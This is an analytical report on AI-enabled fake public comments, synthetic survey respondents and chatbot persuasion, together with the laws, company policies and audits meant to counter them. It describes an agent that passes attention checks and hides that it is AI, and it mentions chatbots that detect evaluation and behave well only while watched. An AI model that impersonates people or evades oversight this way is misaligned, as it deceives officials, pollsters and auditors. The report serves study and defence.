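The Rybar tweets suggest that a new account on X will struggle to find readers, however well it writes. This is less of a problem where people read replies from strangers. The Zurich team's bots on r/changemyview had almost no followers, but they still won arguments because people who start discussions there read the answers. A swarm would probably have its best chance in forums, comment sections and local groups, where 30 accounts can write most of the posts. Outsiders also find it hard to count views there, so there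 might be little evidence for rating a successful operation on the Breakout Scale.

Both camps worry that people may lose faith in elections if they believe AI is being used to meddle with them. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon warns that this may happen even where AI is hardly used that way. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may be glad to be caught, since exposure spreads the same doubt. Anyone reporting an operation that nobody noticed therefore has to make equally clear that it failed.

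## Fake public comments and fake survey answers

Most of the covert operations that used ChatGPT failed because hardly anyone read their posts. Having few readers matters much less when the target is an official or a pollster, because a government agency that invites comments on a new rule will at least count them, and a pollster counts every completed questionnaire.

### The net neutrality comments

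In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received a record number of public comments, more than 22 million. In 2021 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

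Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments supporting the rules. Another 1.6 million fake comments supporting the rules came from a source the investigators couldn't identify.

The industry group had hired six lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details. They were supposed to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* reports that one advertising firm, at the end of a chain of subcontractors, claimed its adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to submit comments. The firm had actually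 copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database dumped online, and most of the rest from a list it had supplied for an earlier FCC consultation. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three other firms agreed to pay more than $4.4 million.

The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. About 9.3 million favoured keeping the rules and about 8.5 million favoured repeal, but the FCC repealed the rules anyway. Internal documents show that the industry campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, which suggests that the campaign already expected him to support it.

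Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American law requires federal agencies to consider what comments argue, but not how many they receive. Journalists do report the number, though. In 2026 the press reported 500,000 comments on a proposal to change the rules for federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the government's website asked anyone attaching a file how many people it represented, and added the answer, up to 999,999, to its public total. In their test, the count for one consultation jumped from 310 to over a million by the next day. Anyone could have invented that many supporters with a single comment and without AI, until the agency that runs the site removed the question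 in September 2026.

### What language models change

Farrell and Schneier wrote in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators detected the 2017 fraud because it was "relatively crude". A campaign that submits the same few texts under a million names leaves an obvious pattern. If a finance ministry receives 20,000 letters against a tax on second homes, software can group those with the same or nearly the same wording. Such a group doesn't prove fraud, since real people also sign form letters, but officials can treat it as one campaign and check some of the names.

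If a language model writes every letter separately, there may be no group of similar letters to find. One letter might come from a pensioner worried about her son's inheritance, and another from a pensioner worried about the village shop. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) had a model pose as hundreds of invented people and answer the same political questions as each of them. The average similarity between the answers was only about 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical.

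Varied wording hides that the letters have one author, but officials can still check where the names came from by comparing them with stolen lists, or ask the supposed writers whether they wrote the letters.

### The Southern California air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, proposed charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. Its agenda items usually attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. In June 2025 the board rejected the proposal by 7 votes to 5.

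Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a firm that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

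The headline overstates the evidence, because nobody has established that AI wrote the emails or that they swayed the vote. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using AI in this campaign, although he confirmed that the firm offers AI tools for personalising messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency's staff found the language and metadata suspicious but did not definitively conclude that the emails were AI-generated.

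It is also unclear how many of the named senders had agreed to write. The agency contacted 172 of them and only five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of names used without consent could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They probably weren't, since people who never wrote may be more likely to protest, or to ignore an unexpected email about it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, quotes a letter in which associations of cities and counties say that "many" people had denied knowledge of the messages, although only three of those who replied to the agency had done so.

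Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written.

Klink replied that CiviClick had made it easy for residents to voice real concerns about costs. Clevinger said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about 4 per cent of them would have had to respond. That is more than twice the response rate one campaign reported for its chatbot in 2026, but his account is possible because sending a prepared email takes less effort than holding a conversation.

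Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink wrote in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he had a reason to claim credit. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action. The vote was 7–5, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. The emails could therefore have mattered without being the main reason for the outcome.

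People elsewhere have made similar complaints. Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area denied sending comments that opposed air-quality rules there. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. In March 2026, legislators asked for an investigation of the Los Angeles case, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had supported the rejected rules.

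### A synthetic survey respondent

Many polls now recruit from online panels, whose members answer surveys for small payments. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that can take these surveys by itself. It gives a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, an invented age, education, income and home state. It also shows the model its earlier answers with each new question, which keeps the answers consistent. For example, an invented 88-year-old with three children reported spending no time at children's sports events because hers had grown up. The program also pauses as if reading, moves the mouse and types one key at a time, with typos.

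Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch bots and people who aren't reading. Westwood gave his program 20 of these checks, 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It also declined 98 per cent of tasks that few people could do, such as reciting the Constitution. It was less convincing on geography because it correctly named about three quarters of state capitals, more than most people would.

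When Westwood gave the model a single instruction to favour the Republican Party, approval of Donald Trump among its simulated respondents rose from 34 to 98 per cent. The mix of party loyalties they reported stayed much the same, so a pollster checking the balance of the sample would not detect the change.

### How few answers could reverse a poll

Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential race, which averaged 1,599 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. The invented example below shows why so few would be enough. Candidate A leads by 32 people in a sample of 1,600, and every fake respondent supports candidate B.

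| | Real answers only | With 33 fakes | With 73 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 784 (49.0%) | 784 (48.0%) | 784 (46.9%) |
| Candidate B | 752 (47.0%) | 785 (48.1%) | 825 (49.3%) |
| Others and undecided | 64 (4.0%) | 64 (3.9%) | 64 (3.8%) |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,633 | 1,673 |

With 33 fake responses, about 2 per cent of the sample, B moves ahead. With 73, B's lead exceeds the poll's margin of error of 2.4 points. Westwood estimated that this would take 55 to 97 fakes. But the usual margin applies to one candidate's share, and the margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice as wide. The attacker in this example would need 112 fakes for B's lead to exceed that wider margin.

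Getting fake respondents into the sample is much harder than writing their answers. If the pollster picks people at random from a panel of 100,000, an attacker would need roughly 2,000 accounts to get 33 into the poll, or fewer if the fakes accept invitations more reliably than people do. Westwood acknowledges that attackers need both accounts and invitations, and that polls that recruit through random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune. A single odd poll is also easier to spot in a presidential race, where there are many others to compare it with, than in a referendum on a tax on second homes, where there might be only one or two.

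### How common fake respondents are

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstated the danger. They distinguish a program that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, which Westwood demonstrated, from one that remains undetected as a member of a panel, which he did not. Panels such as Prolific record each member's identity, devices and past behaviour. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can test the program independently. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction between the two kinds of program is sound.

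A study funded by Prolific found very few fakes, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The company's detector flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey firms, but about 16 per cent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The flagged responses showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots did better than people on the same survey, so many probably came from older, simpler bots. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and doesn't let outsiders examine its detector.

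Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published a more transparent measurement in October, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 tests to AI agents and to people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that separated the two groups well. The best test examined typing rhythm and pasting. Others included instructions in invisible text that only a machine would read.

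| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate is not statistically distinguishable from that of the people tested in person. AI agents don't account for all of the higher rates, because a person at home who pastes in an answer can fail too. The tests could also miss a well-made agent. They caught every agent that outside experts built without knowing the tests, but they caught none of the responses from an agent whose designer knew the tests in advance. However, that designer did not try to beat the fifth test.

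That agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was too slow and expensive to make money. But someone trying to distort a poll doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, the 33 fake answers in the example would cost about $206, not counting the cost of the accounts.

People who cheat to earn a dollar have no reason to favour one candidate, so their answers mostly add noise to a poll, and failure rates of 10 or 20 per cent don't mean that fakes are reversing results. A political attack could do more damage with far fewer fakes. The 33 fakes would make up 2 per cent of the sample, less than the share of real people who failed the tests in person. None of these studies found a political poll manipulated in this way.

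### Assisted and invented opinions

A pensioner who opposes the tax might ask a chatbot to turn her notes into a letter. The letter still expresses her opinion, so it would be wrong to discard it because software flagged it as AI-written. If a lobby sends a letter in her name without asking, as in the net neutrality case, the letter is fake even if a person wrote every word. An agency therefore needs to check whether the named person exists and agrees with the letter, which it can't do by analysing the text.

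California's bill, SB 1159, follows this distinction. The version the committee considered in June 2026 would let people use AI for their own dealings with government, in ordinary quantities, but outlaw using it to pretend that someone had taken part. Critics objected that officials would have to question people about their identity to enforce the bill, even though Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias.

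Even a real opinion is weaker evidence of public feeling when expressing it takes no effort. A British service called Objector scans planning applications, finds grounds for objection and writes the letters. Its users have real complaints, but Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator behind the California bill, told Planning Magazine that the effort of taking part used to show officials what mattered to people, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero.

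In surveys, real people answering with AI are a bigger problem than invented people, and seem to be more common. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though some of them may not have used a chatbot. If the pensioner is asked why she opposes the tax and pastes in a chatbot's answer, the pollster gets reasons generated by a chatbot instead of hers.

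Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors caught simple help of this kind fairly easily but did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole person. Such agents still left traces in their behaviour. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), browser agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for humans. Westwood's program, by contrast, hid its identity because he had told it to answer as a human would.

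A survey panel's identity checks can't catch a member who has an AI agent fill out the whole survey to collect the payment, because she is a real person with a real account. The pollster then records opinions she may not hold.

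## Laws, company rules and other safeguards

Most laws on AI and politics require the sender of a message to disclose something, such as who paid for it or that it comes from a machine, because voters usually can't check who sent it. Few of these laws limit what a chatbot may argue.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, comes closest. Article 5 has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, and on its face it could apply to a lobby's fake pensioners as well as to an owner who slants a chatbot. The European Commission's guidelines break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

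1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a lobby's chatbot invents a figure for how many families a tax on second homes would evict, and a voter believes it and votes against the tax. The first two conditions hold and the third probably does. The fourth is doubtful, because the main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. It mentions wider harm to society mostly as a possible addition to these. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives political targeting as an example of a practice that could significantly affect citizens without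 causing significant harm.

The Commission also exempts "lawful persuasion", which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. A chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the tax using only true statements gives accurate information but hides its aim. It might still count as manipulative, since the Commission notes that under EU consumer law even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision.

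A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but about six months later the Future of Privacy Forum found that none had announced a case.

### Disclosure and political adverts

Article 50 of the same law deals more directly with AI that people could mistake for a human. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to AI. Companies must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, though this duty began on 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Anyone who publishes AI-written text on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless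 a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

Article 50's exception for text reviewed by a person makes sense for a newspaper that uses AI to draft articles. But it also helps a lobby that posts AI-written comments under the names of invented pensioners and pays someone to skim each one first. Article 50 also does little about owners who slant their chatbots' answers. Grok's users already knew they were talking to AI, but they didn't know what instructions it had been given.

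The AI Act also classifies systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. But the law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules to December 2027.

A separate regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* explains that political adverts must carry a label showing who paid, how much, and which audience the advertiser targeted. Online advertisers may target people only with data those people supplied themselves and explicitly agreed to let them use, and may not profile them by sensitive traits such as ethnicity. Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data would have broken several of these rules. The regulation covers adverts in any medium and sponsors based anywhere, according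 to Osborne Clarke (2025), so it may well apply to a chatbot that a campaign pays for.

The targeting rules protect privacy, but the personal data they restrict adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. In the UK experiments, it added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. The label naming the sponsor is probably more useful to voters, but only where platforms carry political adverts. Meta stopped accepting them in the EU in October 2025, calling the requirements unworkable in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Candidates and other users can still post about politics there without paying, and so can people running fake accounts.

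### American law

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to deceive people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote, if the operator also intends to mislead them about whether it is a bot. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

The law has large gaps. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, automatic, so it doesn't cover someone who pastes ChatGPT's text into a fake profile by hand. It covers only bots that try to sell something or influence votes in elections, which excludes the Zurich team's bots on Reddit. It also excludes comments to a regulator, so it would not have applied to the emails about gas furnaces in Los Angeles even if bots had sent them. The law puts the duty on the bot's operator, who may be anonymous and abroad, not on the platform.

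The main federal ruling covers AI-generated voices in phone calls. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. The ruling gives the FCC a clear way to punish callers who use cloned voices, but it doesn't affect what a chatbot writes online.

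No US federal law appears to deal specifically with persuasion by chatbots. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI in campaign adverts, saying that its existing ban on fraudulently posing as a candidate applies whatever the technology. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated that October, backs two Senate bills. One would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, and the other would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for election offices. Neither would stop a chatbot from using invented figures to argue against a tax, as long as it didn't mention the candidates.

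### The free-speech objection

One reason for these gaps is that American courts protect political speech, including much false political speech, more strongly than almost any other kind. Political speech is meant to change voters' minds, and a government that could ban "manipulative" arguments could use that power against its opponents. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content after the creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued.

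The people who run chatbots and the people who want to read their output have free speech rights, even if chatbots themselves do not. Courts have not settled how far those rights protect that output.

Many of these rules don't restrict opinions. Sending a regulator a comment in the name of someone who never wrote it is forgery, whichever side the comment takes. Disclosure rules don't restrict what people argue either. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld disclosure of who pays for political adverts, in the same case in which it struck down limits on corporate spending. But in 1995 it protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a school tax, and a law requiring everyone who gets help from a chatbot to say so might fail for the same reason.

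The hardest case is an owner who slants a chatbot. Free speech matters partly because listeners can weigh what they hear, and they can't do that properly if they think a slanted chatbot is neutral. But newspapers don't have to publish their owners' instructions to editors. The free-speech objection is weak against rules on forged names and strong against rules on what a chatbot may argue. A requirement to publish political instructions in system prompts falls between the two and would probably be challenged in court.

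### What the companies test for

The First Amendment restrains governments, so a company can ban political uses of its chatbot that a legislature could not. Companies also decide which dangers to test for before releasing a model.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling severe risks from new models, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not specify which of these criteria persuasion fails. It said it would handle the risk through its guidelines for how models behave, limits on using its products for campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

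The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because most of a conversation's effect fades within months and opponents have time to answer. But if the vote takes place the next day, the result stands even if voters later change their minds back. The "measurable" criterion should not have been an obstacle, since the UK researchers were measuring persuasion in thousands of people at around that time.

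Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even on the new list of risks for further research. Under the framework, a model's persuasiveness can no longer delay its launch. Investigators can still ban people who misuse ChatGPT, but bans do not address a new version that turns out to be much more persuasive with everyone. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier one, and outsiders learned this only because the UK researchers tested both.

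In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. The company told Axios that its new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold "exploratory" in March 2026 and kept it in the version of the framework it published that April.

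The EU has since made this less optional. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed it, which commits the company to assessing a risk closely related to the one it dropped. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to models and fine their developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

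European Partnership for Democracy (2025) argues that the code treats dangers to democracy too abstractly and should name specific threats to elections, such as vote suppression. Another difficulty is that both the code and Google DeepMind's framework focus on manipulation, while the UK experiments suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by making many factual claims. A model could be extremely persuasive without using any trick that a test for manipulation would detect.

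### Election policies and their limits

OpenAI prohibits using its products to produce "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers honest messages as well as deceptive ones, so a lobby may not use OpenAI's models to write campaign texts to every voter in a state, even under its own name. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for translation, planning and everyday writing. OpenAI also does not accept political adverts.

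Anthropic's published rules are mostly about deception. They forbid deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence political debate, and misleading information about how to vote. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes its preparations for the midterms, which included a banner directing users to a nonpartisan voting guide and several tests of its models:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
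|---|---|---|
| Even-handed treatment of political views | 95% | 96% |
| Appropriate response to 600 election requests, half of them harmful | 100% | 99.8% |
| Appropriate response in simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |

The last row is the most relevant to covert operations, because a real operator can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 6 per cent chance of getting some help, ten attempts would have a 46 per cent chance of getting some at least once. The scores also depend on what the testers ask. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, readily promoted conspiracy theories when researchers told it to.

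Anthropic also tested whether its models could run an influence operation from start to finish without a person prompting them. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were on. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction.

That second result matters because people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. If a lobby runs one on its own computers, no company can see its prompts or close its account, and a user with some technical skill can train away any refusals the developer trained into it. OpenAI banned an account linked to the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the ban could not stop the Chinese teams behind it because they were running open-weight models themselves.

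Articles 5 and 50 of the AI Act apply to open-source systems. But to enforce them, the authorities first have to find out who is running a system, and they would have little power over a police unit in China.

### Labels and warnings

Some safeguards act on the reader, so they could work no matter who runs the model. The simplest is a label saying that AI wrote the message. In 2025 a Stanford team led by Isabel Gallegos showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies, labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

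Orchinik and Rand tried telling people about motives instead. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot meant to change their view on a political issue. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side.

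| What people learned beforehand | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message (Gallegos and colleagues) | No detectable change |
| The chatbot's training data favour the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 23% to 28% lower |
| Someone can prompt chatbots to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 48% lower |

The 95 per cent interval for the last figure is 37 to 60 per cent. These are separate studies with different topics and measures, so the ranking is only suggestive. It makes sense, though, because readers have a reason to doubt an AI that may be taking sides, but no particular reason to doubt a text just because an AI wrote it. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some people which side the chatbot would take, and this worked no better than the general warning. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI as a whole.

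A cut of about half is a lot for a few sentences of text, but the conditions were close to ideal. People read the warning just before talking to a chatbot that really was trying to persuade them, and gave their opinions straight afterwards. On a real chatbot, the warning would also appear above recipes and holiday plans, and most users would probably soon stop reading it. The experiments also can't show whether the warning makes people more discerning or just harder to persuade. If it would equally weaken a chatbot's attempts to correct a conspiracy theory, putting it on every chatbot could do some harm. Orchinik and Rand call for research on this.

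A longer lesson might have a more lasting effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing a language model in training, which also lowered their odds of being persuaded by AI. They rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, but those ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion, so it isn't clear why the exercise worked.

### Auditing a chatbot from outside

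An owner who secretly slants a chatbot has no reason to warn its users, so someone else has to find the slant. Auditors could write 200 questions about the tax on second homes, half from the point of view of supporters and half from that of opponents. Every month they would ask the chatbot these questions through the ordinary app, using new accounts. People who aren't told the month would then judge which side each answer favours. With 200 answers a month, the share favouring the tax could shift by about 10 points from month to month by chance, so auditors could detect a fall from 50 to 38 per cent but not a fall from 50 to 45.

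The auditors would then need to find the cause. If rival chatbots changed in the same month, the likely explanation is new evidence about the tax. If only one changed, the auditors could put the same questions to its underlying model without the owner's system prompt, as the *New York Times* did with Grok. Companies can help by publishing their own tests. Anthropic has released the questions and method behind its even-handedness scores, so anyone can rerun the test, though a company can train a model to do well on questions it knows in advance.

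Asking a chatbot about the tax would not reveal whether it slips its arguments into conversations about other things. In the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, the chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4 per cent of conversations. At that rate, auditors who held 100 everyday conversations would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one mention. But they would have to notice that a subject kept coming up without knowing beforehand which one to look for, and compare the rate with that of an ordinary chatbot.

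Auditors can't assume that a chatbot treats them like everyone else. The European Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that detects when it is being evaluated and behaves well until the evaluation ends. Even without such deception, a chatbot that remembers its users may answer a known conservative differently from a known liberal, and an auditor's new account has no history to trigger the difference. To find this slant, auditors would need real users to share their conversations, or a regulator such as the AI Office to use its power to inspect the model from the inside.
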